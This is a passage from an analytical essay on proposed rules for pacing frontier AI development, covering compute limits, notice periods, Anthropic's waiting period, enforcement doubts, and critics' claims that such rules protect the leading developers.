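A common rule therefore protects a developer from losing customers to a better model, but it may start a price war over the models already on sale. The risk limit avoids some of this by putting the compute to other uses. AI Futures Project suggests that developers might agree to use safer methods that need ten times as much compute, and extra monitoring would add to that.

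A limit would be less costly to developers if it were announced well before it took effect. With 18 months' notice from Congress, they could order less, since most of the capacity for that period would still be unbooked. A limit that began next month would apply to machines they had already ordered. Legislators could also reduce the disruption by deciding in advance who would pay for unused capacity, a question New York eventually settled for Shoreham. If suppliers had to share the loss, they would charge more for new contracts, and if the public paid, developers would have less reason to order carefully.

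Domestic rules would also protect developers for a limited time. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Anthropic could pay its bills through a year-long halt, so its contracts would become a serious obstacle at about the same time as foreign competition. OpenAI's finances are tighter, so it could run into trouble sooner.

None of these rules would make it easier to slow down unless developers believed that their rivals were obeying them. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day wait and decides for itself what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside the company saw the original date of its delayed training run. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Zvi,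 who writes the thezvi blog, supports legal requirements for audits but doubts that they would have "teeth", since a company could satisfy the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose.

### Do the rules protect the leaders?

Many critics think pacing rules would mainly benefit the companies that propose them. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that the largest developers can afford the lawyers, and would write the rules and shut others out. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls it "pretty convenient" for a company to want its rivals to pause while its own revenue continues. Scientific American noted that Anthropic made its June proposal days after confidentially filing to sell shares. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times described Amodei's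 September plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

Motives aside, the objection is partly right about the economics. A rule makes slowing affordable by protecting a developer's revenue from competitors with better models. Anthropic needs that protection to pay for a long halt, but a challenger would see it as a barrier. The protection might also mean higher prices or slower improvement for customers.

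The size of the barrier to newcomers depends on the rule. Amodei's waiting period would restrict only companies at the frontier, so a developer that was behind could keep working at full speed and might narrow the gap. The 70% rule could be much worse for newcomers. A company with no customers could train almost nothing under it, while Anthropic and OpenAI already have large businesses to count towards the quota. AI Futures Project would apply the rule only to frontier companies, which would protect small startups. But a well-funded challenger would face the quota once it built a competitive model, possibly before it had many customers. Legislators could give such companies a few years to reach the quota, but this exemption would weaken the slowdown, because a challenger at the frontier can create the same dangers as an established developer.
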